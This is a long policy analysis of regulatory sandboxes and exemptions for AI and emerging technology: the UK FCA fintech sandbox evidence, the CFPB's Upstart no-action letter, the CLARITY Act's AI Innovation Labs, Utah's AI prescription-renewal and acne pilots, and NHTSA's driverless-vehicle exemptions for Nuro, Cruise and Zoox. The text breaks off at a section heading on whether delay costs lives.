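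*Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) found that firms raised 15 percent more capital after entering the sandbox run by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), and that their probability of raising any capital rose by 50 percent. Entry also improved firms' survival rates and increased their patenting. The FCA admitted firms in successive cohorts of a few dozen at most, so the economists could compare firms already in the sandbox with firms that would enter later. An earlier version of the paper, *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, also used a matched group of firms that never entered.

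Selection bias is an obvious concern, because the FCA rejected about two-thirds of the early applicants, and a regulator looking for promising products will tend to pick firms that investors would have liked anyway. Comparing early entrants with later ones removes much of this bias, because both groups passed the same screening.

The comparison with later entrants accounts less well for timing. Firms must be ready to test before they can enter, and a start-up that is ready to test is often also ready to raise money. A firm that enters a year later may be a year behind. The matched group has a different weakness. Economists can match firms on characteristics such as age and sector, but the FCA also saw each firm's plans when deciding which to admit. A cleaner test would compare firms that narrowly got in with firms that narrowly missed.

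Even if the whole effect is real, the study can't show that relief from the rules caused it. Investors struggle to judge a young financial firm, partly because they can't tell how regulators will treat its product. When a firm enters the sandbox, investors learn that the FCA has looked at it closely and was still willing to admit it. Cornelli and colleagues think the sandbox helped both by giving investors information and by reducing regulatory costs or uncertainty. A firm can get either benefit without a waiver, since advice on what a rule requires also reduces uncertainty. The study therefore supports the British package of vetting, advice and occasional relief as a whole.

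More money for sandbox firms could also mean less for equally good firms outside. In *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022) found evidence of positive externalities, or benefits to non-participants. This makes it less likely that the sandbox merely drew investment away from other firms.

None of these outcomes measures how customers fared. A lender that found a new way to overcharge people would also raise more capital, be more likely to survive and gain more patents. To test the claim about safety, researchers would need to compare complaints, losses, prices and refusals at sandbox firms with those at similar firms outside. They would also need to follow customers after the test, because a loan that looks fine after six months can go bad in its third year. The absence of a known scandal is only mildly reassuring, because small tests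 with refund guarantees were unlikely to produce one.

### The Upstart letter

The best-known American case, which does include data on borrowers, is that of Upstart, an online lending platform whose AI model considers applicants' education and work history as well as their credit record. In September 2017 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued its first no-action letter, to Upstart. Staff wrote that they had no present intention to recommend action against the company under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The letter was to last three years, and in return Upstart agreed to check its model for discrimination and share data with the bureau.

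In August 2019 the bureau published results supplied by Upstart. The company's model approved 27 percent more applicants than a traditional model would have, at average interest rates 16 percent lower. It approved applicants with middling credit scores, from 620 to 660, about twice as often. Approvals rose by 23 to 29 percent in every racial, ethnic and sex group that Upstart tested.

If those figures are right, the model helped a lot of people. But the comparison was with a hypothetical traditional model, and a rise in every group's approvals doesn't mean that the gap between groups has shrunk. For example, if the traditional model approved 40 of every 100 white applicants and 20 of every 100 Black applicants, approving 27 percent more of each group would give about 51 and 25, and the gap would grow from 20 points to about 25. The bureau also reported that Upstart's fair-lending tests had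 found no disparities that required further analysis. But those tests compared the new model with the traditional one, so they are a poor way to catch a disparity that both models share.

Critics focused on Upstart's use of education. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, compared the loan offers Upstart made to hypothetical applicants who differed only in where they had studied. On a five-year loan of $30,000, a graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, would have paid about $3,500 more than a graduate of New York University. The comparison shows how a model can produce racial differences without using race, but a handful of hypothetical applicants can't establish how Upstart's model treats Black borrowers overall. Upstart disputed the analysis.

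Although the no-action letter did not require it, Upstart then agreed with the advocacy group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to let the law firm Relman Colfax examine its model and publish the findings. Relman Colfax found sizeable gaps in approval rates between Black and white applicants. It also looked for alternative models with smaller gaps, but the two companies never agreed on whether those were accurate enough to use. The public learned more about the model's fairness from this private arrangement than from the bureau's update.

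The bureau issued a second three-year letter in November 2020, but it lasted only until June 2022. Upstart wanted to add many new variables to its model, and under the letter it had to tell the bureau first. When the bureau wanted time to review the changes, Upstart asked it to end the letter, and the bureau did. The bureau scrapped the whole no-action policy a few months later.

This case poses a problem for both sides of the debate over waivers. Upstart kept lending without the letter, which suggests that by 2022 it didn't need special treatment to use AI. The letter may have mattered more in 2017, when banks were warier of such models. But the condition that led Upstart to give up the letter also let the regulator see what it was allowing. Lenders change their AI models often, so a regulator that approves one version and doesn't review the next will soon be supervising a model that is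 no longer in use.

### AI Innovation Labs in the CLARITY Act

The American proposal began as a stand-alone bill. In July 2025 Representative French Hill, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the *Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). Its stated purpose was to let firms experiment with AI "without expectation of enforcement actions". Senator Mike Rounds sponsored a Senate bill of the same name (U.S. Senate, 2025). A year later Senate Republicans merged two committees' cryptocurrency bills into one, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Senate Republicans Release Updated Crypto Market Structure Text* (2026) lists AI innovation labs among the additions.

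Section 10509 of the July 22, 2026 text of the U.S. Senate's *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act* would have six agencies each set up a lab: the Federal Reserve, the CFPB, two other bank regulators, and the regulators of credit unions and of federal housing finance. Any firm that one of them regulates, from a small online lender to the largest bank in the country, could apply to test a financial product or service that makes "substantial use" of AI. An AI developer could apply only if one of the six regulated it, though it would benefit if its customers could use its models more freely. The section excludes insurance.

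The applicant picks a regulation and proposes another way of complying with it, called an "alternative compliance strategy". It must explain why the alternative is essential to its operations and how it would manage the risks. It must also explain how the project would benefit the public or consumers, how it would help efficiency, innovation, risk management or compliance, and why it would not endanger the financial system or national security. The project must also be consistent with the purposes of the anti-money-laundering laws. The agency has to approve the application if the applicant shows that it more likely than not meets these standards.

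As in Cruz's bill, only regulations can be waived. A firm may also seek relief from another agency's regulation, but both agencies must agree. For instance, a national bank that wanted to change how it complied with the credit-denial rule would need approval from its own regulator and the CFPB. During the test, its regulator could enforce the rule only as the strategy set out.

The agency has 120 days to decide and can extend the deadline by another 120. If it still hasn't decided, the application takes effect automatically, apparently on whatever terms the applicant wrote. A firm approved this way would have had no more scrutiny than one that never applied, so investors would learn nothing from its admission. What investors learned from a firm's admission may partly explain the British results.

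Section 10501 of the same bill contains a second, much more cautious sandbox for products that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversee.

| | AI Innovation Labs | SEC and CFTC sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Any firm that one of the six agencies regulates | US firms with at most 25 employees and $10 million in annual revenue |
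| Scale | The applicant proposes limits, and the agency can add more | At most $20 million of other people's money per firm, and 20 projects a year per commission |
| Length | At least one year, with no maximum | At most two years, with one possible extra year |
| What the public learns | Aggregate yearly reports to Congress, without firms' names | Each firm posts its application and progress reports online, minus confidential details |
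| How a regulator stops a test | It asks a court for an order, on listed grounds | It orders the firm to stop if the firm has broken the conditions or the law |

The SEC and CFTC sandbox looks much like the British one, with small firms, short tests and caps on the money at risk. Evidence that sandboxes help start-ups raise money is reasonably good support for the SEC and CFTC version. Large banks have no trouble raising money, so this evidence is little help in judging whether they need AI waivers.

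Section 10509 has some safeguards. Agencies could still act against fraud, market manipulation and practices that threaten a bank's soundness. They could also ask a federal court to halt a project that posed an immediate danger to consumers or a risk to financial markets, a clearer way to stop a harmful test than Cruz's bill offers. Each agency would have to write detailed rules after 60 days of public comment, including penalties for firms that broke their terms.

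But going to court is slow, and "immediate danger" poorly describes a model that overcharges some borrowers unnoticed. The section does not require firms to report harm as it happens or to tell customers that they are part of a test. An agency could make either a condition of approval if it decided in time.

### The case for the labs, and the objections

Supporters argued that the stand-alone bill fitted the White House's AI Action Plan, according to the government technology news site FedScoop. In the U.S. Senate's *Section-by-Section Digital Asset Market Clarity Act* (2026), Tim Scott and John Boozman, the two committee chairmen behind the merged bill, stress that firms would apply through their main regulator and must show that the project poses no systemic risk. Their summary makes the entry test sound easier than it is, suggesting that a project could qualify by serving the public interest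 or by increasing competitiveness. The bill requires both a business benefit and a benefit to the public or to consumers.

Section 10509 has a better case than the one its sponsors have made. The regulator that knows the rule decides, and no White House office can overrule it. The firm has to propose another way of complying, so the original rule still serves as a baseline. Examiners already visit banks regularly, so they could notice problems in a test that nobody would see in a less supervised industry. If a rule requires a procedure that makes no sense for AI, this is a reasonable way to find a replacement.

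A coalition of 78 civil rights, labour and consumer groups attacked the proposal in a letter to the Senate's leaders dated July 31, 2026. The signatories included the American Civil Liberties Union, Consumer Reports and Americans for Financial Reform (2026). They accepted that AI can cut costs, catch fraud and widen access to credit. PYMNTS reported that they objected to exemptions, not to AI in finance.

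The coalition argued most persuasively that financial firms already use AI for underwriting, trading and customer service within existing law. A firm that wants an exemption should therefore be able to name the rule that stops it and explain why complying is unreasonable. The signatories also described harms that the FCA studies did not measure, such as automated fraud checks that freeze people's accounts without good reason and chatbots that give customers wrong information. They warned that credit models tend to amplify existing discrimination, and that banks could use AI risk models to make their risks look smaller.

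Some of the critics' claims went too far. They said firms could deploy AI "without regulatory supervision, oversight, or enforcement", but an agency would normally approve the strategy and could enforce its terms. They also said virtually any company using AI could request "full waivers" of civil rights, consumer and investor protection laws, but Section 10509 covers regulations and leaves those laws in force. Most investor protection rules come from the SEC, which is not one of the six agencies, although FedScoop listed it among those in the stand-alone bill.

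Their warning that injured people would have "little to no path for redress" is harder to dismiss. Section 10509 does not mention private lawsuits, while Cruz's bill expressly preserves them. A rejected borrower could presumably still sue under the credit Act. But that Act protects a lender that relied in good faith on the bureau's official approval, and a lender in a lab would surely argue that the approval of its strategy counts. Adding a sentence that preserves private lawsuits regardless of what the agency has approved would resolve the question.

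Several of the same groups wrote again in September, this time to the Senate Banking Committee as well as the leadership. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Coalition Urges Senate Not to Let Companies Waive Financial Regulations for AI* (2026), the signatories asked senators not to advance section 10509 in a procedural vote on September 15. They said exemptions would put consumers' privacy and financial security at greater risk.

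### The September vote and after

The Senate blocked the bill that day, but mostly for other reasons. The motion needed 60 votes and failed 49 to 50, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026). EconoTimes' *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules* (2026) reports that every Democrat who voted opposed it, along with four Republicans and two independents.

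The main disputes were about cryptocurrency. A key sticking point in July was how to limit the ability of presidents, members of Congress and other officials to profit from digital assets while in office, according to The Block's *Senate releases latest version of Clarity Act including software developer protections* (2026). The Block's *Senate Republicans unveil revised crypto bill ahead of key Clarity Act vote* (2026) reported that Republicans published a revised text five days before the vote without significant changes to that part. Opponents also thought the bill too lenient on the industry. NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) describes their complaint that it gave most oversight to the CFTC, a much smaller regulator than the SEC. Banks and crypto firms were also fighting over crypto's place in the banking business, according to PYMNTS's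 *Senate Clarity Act Vote Tees Up Crypto Collision With Traditional Finance* (2026).

The 78 groups may have reduced support for the bill, but senators never voted on the AI labs separately, so the result is weak evidence of how many of them object to AI waivers. It also gives the sponsors little reason to drop the idea.

The bill is still pending. In November, Cynthia Lummis, the Wyoming Republican who leads the Banking Committee's work on digital assets, was still defending it, and senators had not voted on final passage (EconoTimes, 2026, *Lummis Frames CLARITY Act Dispute Around Crypto Contract Terms*). The House passed its own version in 2025, but the CLARITY Act and the stand-alone AI bill face the same January deadline as Cruz's bill. *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over* (Daodu, 2026) discusses that deadline.

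## Utah's agreements with AI companies

Utah already grants the kind of AI waiver that Congress is debating. Since late 2025 the state has let one company's AI renew prescriptions for chronic conditions, and in October 2026 a second company's AI began writing new prescriptions for acne. Supporters of sandboxes argue that regulators learn how to regulate a new technology by supervising its use, and the pilots offer a chance to check this.

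### The law and the Office

Utah makes these agreements under its *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024), which the legislature amended in 2026. The act created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy inside the state's commerce department to study AI's risks and benefits and recommend legislation. The Office can sign a regulatory mitigation agreement with a company and the agency responsible for a rule. The agreement lets the company use AI "despite a law or rule" that might otherwise prevent it. If a company needs clarity more than an exemption, the Office and the agency can instead sign an agreement that explains how existing law applies.

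Anyone who uses AI in Utah, or wants to, can apply. Applicants must show that they have the expertise and money to run the test, that they have a plan for monitoring risks, and that the test's scale is suitably limited. They must also show "potential substantial consumer benefits that may outweigh identified risks". This standard is easy to meet, since applicants don't have to show that the benefits will occur or that they would outweigh the risks. The Office can still reject applicants who meet it.

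Utah's programme is broader than Cruz's SANDBOX Act because it can relax state statutes as well as regulations, but it is more cautious in most other respects. The head of the responsible agency must sign, so no other office can overrule the regulator. An agreement lasts at most 12 months and can be extended twice, for 12 months each time, so the maximum is three years, compared with ten under the SANDBOX Act. The Office can end an agreement at any time and for any reason. It must also audit participants regularly and report to a legislative committee every year.

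The early agreements were modest. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* mentions ElizaChat, a mental health app that schools can offer to teenagers, and Dentacor, which helps diagnose some dental conditions. The prescribing pilots have been much more controversial.

### An AI that renews prescriptions

Doctronic, a company that offers medical advice from an AI and video visits with doctors, signed its agreement in October 2025. The Utah Department of Commerce announced the pilot the following January in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), describing it as a faster way for people with chronic conditions to renew their medicines.

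The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which kept that title after it was signed, sets the terms for renewing prescriptions with AI. A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacy dispensing records. The AI then asks whether the medicine is working and about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent changes in health. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the AI sends the pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new drug or change a dose, and it must pass complicated cases to a doctor. The original list had 192 medications, including statins, antidepressants and vitamins, but no controlled substances.

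Without the agreement, Doctronic would risk a case for practising medicine without a licence. The state's Division of Professional Licensing promised not to bring such a case over these renewals as long as the company keeps to the agreement's terms. The agreement also relaxes parts of the telehealth law, including a duty to keep medical records and make them available to patients.

Under another clause, the Division will not enforce its rules on unprofessional conduct against a Doctronic doctor whose only involvement is to be the named prescriber on the AI's renewals. A patient could still sue the doctor. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the licensing standards for the responsible clinicians as "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with this clause.

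Doctronic must report to the Office monthly on how many renewals the AI approved and refused, how often doctors agreed with it, and any complaints or harm to patients it learns of. Human review shrinks in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews every decision afterwards. After that, doctors check 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month. Because doctors approve every renewal in the first phase, Fortune (2026) was wrong to describe the pilot, when it began, as the first time in the United States that an AI had received clinical authority without human oversight. That description could become roughly true of individual renewals in the later phases.

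The Doctronic agreement tracks how often doctors agree with the AI but sets no minimum rate. A later agreement with Legion Health, whose AI renews some psychiatric medicines, sets minimum rates. Doctors must agree with more than 98 percent of the AI's first 250 decisions and more than 99 percent of the next 1,000 before review loosens, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy.

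### The doctors' objections and the state's replies

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. They had learned of the pilot only after it started. They argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, because someone has to check the dose, look for side effects and new drug interactions, and ask whether the medicine still works. Patients who keep renewing without that assessment may stay on the wrong treatment for months or years. Drug Topics (2026), a pharmacy trade magazine, quoted the example that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, while Doctronic's AI can't.

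The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a doctor was still approving every renewal and that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. It also invited the Board to examine the pilot's data and comment on future proposals. This was a good answer to the request for immediate suspension, but it will no longer be one once renewals go to pharmacies without a doctor's approval. The response also did not explain why nobody had consulted the Board earlier.

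In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) addressed a harder objection, that the AI usually lacks the patient's full medical record. A dispensing record shows that a pharmacy supplied a drug, but not whether the patient's kidneys have since got worse. The Office replied that many ordinary renewals rely on equally limited information. For example, covering doctors approve requests from a queue, and Utah pharmacists can give an emergency refill without the prescriber's authorisation. The Office conceded that the comparison is imperfect. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, a local pharmacist may know them, and a patient's history matters most in chronic illness.

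Requiring the full record would shut out many people the pilot is supposed to help. The memo cites an estimate that 22 percent of Utah adults have no primary care provider. As a compromise, the Office recommended that Doctronic urge patients to share their records or take a free telehealth visit, and record why any patients decline. This seems sensible while doctors review every renewal, but less obviously so once they no longer do.

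The Office also cited an estimate that links about 125,000 American deaths a year to patients not taking medicines as prescribed. That figure is little help in judging the pilot because the Office did not estimate how many of the deaths followed a lapsed prescription. People also skip medicines because of cost, side effects or forgetfulness.

The same review found a serious problem in Doctronic's terms of service. The company stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The agreement with the state preserved patients' right to sue, but that right would have been of little use if a court had upheld those terms. The Office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. It now bars companies in the programme from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm, and requires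 them to insure against harm from AI or set aside their own funds.

The Office also proposed stricter rules for the riskier drugs on the list, such as screening questions before each renewal of a blood thinner. According to the Office, Doctronic's list no longer includes flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, or butalbital, a sedative in some headache medicines.

### What the results show so far

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published an early assessment in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, after about three months of operation. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic analyzed the cases in which its doctors disagreed with the AI and rated none above "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers found that the system was vulnerable to deliberate attempts to mislead it, but the Office thought the safeguards made harm to typical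 users unlikely. The Office had no robust evidence of benefits, because most measurements of them were due in later phases.

*Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the Medical Board, reports that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, and that the system tended to be too cautious. Normal disagreement among doctors is the right baseline, but the slides give neither the agreement rate nor the number of cases. Agreement also doesn't ensure a good outcome, because a doctor who reviews the same incomplete record as the AI will tend to miss the same kidney problem.

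Even less evidence was available before launch. Doctronic's proposal relied on a study of 500 urgent-care video visits, co-written by the company's chief executive, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2 percent of the time. But urgent care is a different task from renewing medicines for chronic conditions. Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy who sits on the Office's advisory group, assessed the pilot in a medical journal. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that she found its safeguards meaningful. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* adds that the same analysis highlighted the limited evidence before launch and the need for independent evaluation. Utah has since commissioned outside checks of Doctronic's data.

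### New prescriptions for acne

Nolla Health's pilot goes further than Doctronic's because the AI makes the first treatment decision. Adults in Utah submit photos of their face and answer questions, and the system chooses from a short list of creams and gels. It can't prescribe pills, and it must block or refer anyone who has severe acne, is pregnant or is breastfeeding. The service starts at $4.99 a month, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026).

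A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, then reviews decisions after they are made for patients 101 to 500. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that these later reviews happen daily, that doctors will check a weekly sample after the 500th patient, and that the pilot ends on October 5, 2027. The Office's general description of such pilots includes a stricter first stage, in which two doctors independently approve each prescription. The Office also requires companies to report a severe adverse event within 24 hours and return to full human review.

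Mild acne is a reasonable place to start because the wrong cream will usually cause irritation or waste a few weeks, and most patients can stop using it. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of its AI's recommendations. They could still have disagreed in nearly one case in 25, and the figure alone doesn't show whether they disagreed over two acceptable creams or a missed diagnosis.

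### What a few hundred patients can reveal

A clean record in a small pilot is weak evidence that rare harms are absent. Suppose a treatment harms one patient in 1,000, each patient's risk is independent, and reviewers recognise every case. The chance that Nolla would find no harm among its 500 reviewed patients would then be 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61 percent.

The table shows the chance of seeing no cases at all for several sample sizes.

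| Patients reviewed | Harm strikes 1 in 100 | Harm strikes 1 in 1,000 | Harm strikes 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla's first stage) | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 250 (Doctronic's original first phase) | 8% | 78% | 98% |
| 500 (Nolla's first two stages) | 0.7% | 61% | 95% |
| 1,250 (Doctronic's original first two phases) | under 0.01% | 29% | 88% |
| 3,000 | under 0.01% | 5% | 74% |

If no cases of a harm appear among 500 patients, the state can be 95 percent confident only that the true rate is below about one in 167. The state would need nearly 3,000 patients to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects one in 1,000.

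A few hundred reviews are much better at catching common failures than rare ones. Legion passes its first stage only if doctors disagree with at most four of its decisions in 250 cases. If doctors would disagree with 4 percent of its decisions overall, it would have only about a 3 percent chance of passing.

Doctronic could originally leave the first phase after 250 cases across all drugs. Its list contained only a handful of blood thinners, so the AI might have advanced after handling almost no prescriptions for the most dangerous drugs. The Office has since required 250 prescriptions within each group of medicines before that group can advance. This is an improvement, but a harm that occurs in one in 1,000 cases within a single group would still have a 78 percent chance of not appearing in that group's 250 cases.

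Random checks in the last phase add less protection than they seem to. If ten renewals in 10,000 go wrong, a random 10 percent sample has a 35 percent chance of including none of them, and a 5 percent sample has a 60 percent chance. To find rare harms, the state needs to follow up with patients and check hospital records, because a patient who ends up in hospital may never tell Doctronic, which has to report only the harms "of which Participant becomes aware".

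Even a confirmed injury would not show that the AI is worse than a doctor, because patients also suffer side effects from prescriptions that doctors renew. If the normal rate of some harm is one in 1,000 and the AI doubles it, a conventional trial would need roughly 23,500 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Doctronic's agreement doesn't provide for a comparison group. The Office acknowledges that people who choose an AI service may differ from other patients in unknown ways.

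### Do regulators learn by experiment?

Like supporters of Cruz's bill, the Office argues that old rules can needlessly block useful AI products. A supervised trial is supposed to show whether such a rule needs updating and how.

So far, Utah has learned mostly from reading documents and listening to experts rather than from results in patients. Officials could have found Doctronic's malpractice disclaimer before they signed the agreement. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* now lists the customer agreement among the documents that an applicant provides before signing. The Medical Board could have raised its concerns about heart drugs before launch if anyone had asked. These lessons support careful vetting at least as much as they support experiments on the public.

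Still, nobody had much reason to write rules for an AI that renews blood thinners until a company proposed one. Because the agreements are temporary and easy to change, Utah could tighten the terms without passing a new law. Some questions can only be answered by studying real patients, such as whether people in rural areas run out of medicine less often, or why they refuse to share their records. The studies of Britain's financial sandbox measured firms' funding and survival but not their customers' welfare, so Utah could produce more relevant evidence than they did if it collects the outcome data it plans to.

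Utah would learn more if it treated the pilots as parts of one study. Doctronic, Legion and August AI all work on refills, though August AI's approved pilot had not begun in early October. If the companies measured harm the same way, the state could combine their results and detect rarer problems than it could from any one pilot. The state may lack the capacity to do this, because officials asked the Medical Board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals. Another weakness is that the performance thresholds determine when an AI can move to lighter review, but not what evidence should lead Utah to rewrite its prescribing law or leave it alone.

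### Federal limits and the Texas programme

Utah can relax only its own rules, so federal drug and device law still limits these pilots. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's system may be a medical device that needs review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). She also asked whether the law allows an AI to prescribe an acne treatment or reserves this for licensed human physicians.

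Utah's partial answer is that every prescription carries a licensed doctor's name, which may help settle who is prescribing but not whether the software is a medical device. Doctronic's agreement makes the company responsible for obtaining any federal permission it needs, and the Office states that its pilots do not interfere with the FDA's jurisdiction. A company could therefore comply with its Utah agreement and still break federal law.

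Texas has a similar programme under its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026. The state's Department of Information Resources runs it. Companies can test for up to 36 months, longer than Utah's initial trial, and report quarterly, which is less often than in Utah. The longer period would give slow harms more time to appear, but someone would have to monitor for them. The health-care law firm Hooper Lundy lists Texas among the states where authority over clinical AI remains unsettled, and expects that disputes like the one with Utah's Medical Board may follow there.

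## Safety exemptions for driverless vehicles

American vehicle law has allowed temporary exemptions from safety standards since 1968, so it offers a much longer record than Utah's pilots. The Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards cover equipment such as brakes, lamps and mirrors, and manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles comply. A car with no steering wheel or pedals can't meet all of the standards, so its maker must get an exemption from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, before it can sell the car or charge for rides. Supporters of faster and larger exemptions argue that driverless cars are safer than human drivers, so delay leads to more deaths.

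A fully self-driving vehicle needs no approval from NHTSA if it has the required human controls, according to the Reuters reporter David Shepardson. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, built its service on cars with steering wheels and pedals, so it has not needed a federal exemption, though it has needed state permits.

### What an applicant must show

Under the U.S. Code's *General exemptions*, NHTSA has to find that an exemption is in the public interest and that at least one of four grounds applies:

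- Complying would cause substantial economic hardship to a manufacturer that has tried in good faith to comply. Only firms that made 10,000 vehicles or fewer in their latest year of production can use this ground.
- The exemption would help the manufacturer develop or test a new safety feature that is at least as safe as the standard.
- The exemption would help it develop or test a low-emission vehicle without unreasonably lowering the vehicle's safety.
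- Complying would prevent it from selling a vehicle whose overall safety at least equals that of non-exempt vehicles.

An exemption for hardship can last up to three years. An exemption on any other ground can last up to two years and cover no more than 2,500 vehicles sold in any 12-month period. NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions* applies the cap to robotaxis that a company keeps and operates for paying passengers, as well as to cars it sells. To renew an exemption, a manufacturer must apply again, and the public can comment each time.

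The fourth ground suits driverless cars best, and it is stricter than the SANDBOX Act's test, under which a company's own efficiency can help outweigh a risk. The word "overall" allows a vehicle to do worse than the standard in one respect if it makes up for this in another.

### The petitions of Nuro, Cruise and Zoox

| Vehicle | Petition filed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise AV, a General Motors car without a steering wheel | January 2018 | GM withdrew it in 2020 without a decision |
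| Nuro R2, a delivery robot | October 2018 | NHTSA approved up to 5,000 vehicles over two years in February 2020 |
| Cruise Origin, a shuttle-like robotaxi | February 2022 | GM and Cruise withdrew it in October 2024 without a decision |
| Zoox robotaxi | August 2025 | NHTSA approved up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years in July 2026 |

Nuro had the easiest case for an exemption because its R2 carried groceries rather than people and drove no faster than 25 miles per hour. NHTSA excused it from rules on mirrors, windscreen material and rear-view cameras, and required Nuro to report on its operations and consult the communities where it operated. The R2 had no occupants for a windscreen to protect. Nuro never built close to the 5,000 robots allowed, so the cap did not limit it.

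GM's experience is the best evidence that the process was too slow. NHTSA left the Origin petition undecided for 32 months, and a company can plan around a refusal more easily than around a delay. In July 2024 GM shelved the Origin, and its chief executive, Mary Barra, told shareholders that switching to a version of the Chevrolet Bolt would remove regulatory uncertainty about the Origin's unusual design. But by then Cruise, GM's driverless-car subsidiary, had also lost its California permits because of its conduct after a crash. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business that December.

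Zoox, which Amazon owns, first tried to do without an exemption. In 2022 it certified that its robotaxi met every standard, and NHTSA opened an investigation in March 2023. Zoox wrote to the agency that the rules could be seen as ambiguous, because NHTSA had already recognised that a vehicle didn't need a driver's seat or certain manual controls. The agency maintained that Zoox needed an exemption.

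NHTSA and Zoox settled their dispute in August 2025. According to the TechCrunch story *Federal regulators give Zoox an exemption for its custom-built robotaxis*, NHTSA closed its investigation and Zoox agreed to remove or cover every statement that its vehicles complied with federal safety standards. NHTSA also gave Zoox an exemption for demonstrations, the first for American-built vehicles under a programme opened to them that April. In its letter, NHTSA limited the exemption to listed vehicles and barred Zoox from charging for rides.

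Zoox applied for its commercial exemption on August 22, 2025. The Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* (2026) lists the eight standards involved, which cover defrosting, wipers, lamps, rear visibility, brakes, glazing and two kinds of occupant protection. The request was probably less drastic than the list makes it look, because Zoox asked for relief from only parts of each standard, and NHTSA's own planned revisions to the two occupant-protection standards concern sun visors and warning labels.

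The public sent 120 comments, but people outside the agency could read only redacted versions of some evidence that Zoox had kept confidential. MEMA (2026), which represents vehicle suppliers, argued that exemptions produce data for future rules. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned in its *Comment on Zoox NHTSA Exemption Petition* that forcing Zoox to add features for human drivers could interfere with the driving system. A passenger could grab the wheel, for example, but Waymo's service suggests that companies can manage the problem. The Transportation Trades Department, AFL-CIO, a federation of transport unions, opposed the petition in *Zoox Must Adhere to National Roadway Safety Standards* (2026).

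NHTSA (2026) granted the exemption on the ground of equal overall safety. The exemption runs from July 31, 2026 to July 31, 2028. The decision took just over eleven months.

### Who checks the driving?

Wipers, defrosters and mirrors protect people by helping the driver see. When software drives, a clean windscreen does little for safety, and the equivalent protection is sensors that work in rain or fog. This makes it hard to judge whether such a car is as safe as a normal one without judging how well it drives.

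Yet NHTSA thinks its power to do this is limited. In its Zoox decision, quoted in Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026), the agency noted that no performance requirements exist for automated driving systems and said it had "no authority to require a higher level of safety performance" when deciding on an exemption. Axios concludes that these decisions must focus on the vehicle, such as whether it can stop as quickly as a car with a brake pedal, and not on the overall safety of the self-driving technology.

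NHTSA's guidance suggests, but does not require, that applicants describe the driving system's crash history, the limits of its sensors and its behaviour in emergencies. The agency can use this evidence to decide whether an exemption is in the public interest and to set conditions on where and how the cars operate. Transport Topics' *Amazon's Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis* mentions that Zoox had recently recalled its software over how its vehicles navigate heavy smoke, a fault that a car could have even if its wipers, mirrors and brake pedals were perfect.

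The conditions on Zoox partly fill the gap. Zoox must follow an "operational authorization", which NHTSA can tighten or expand as the technology develops. The agency can also end an exemption that no longer serves the public interest, and anyone may petition it to do so. NHTSA plans to publish each authorization, but it intends to discuss the conditions with the applicant beforehand, and the guidance doesn't provide for public comment when a company later asks to expand its operations.

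### Does delay cost lives?

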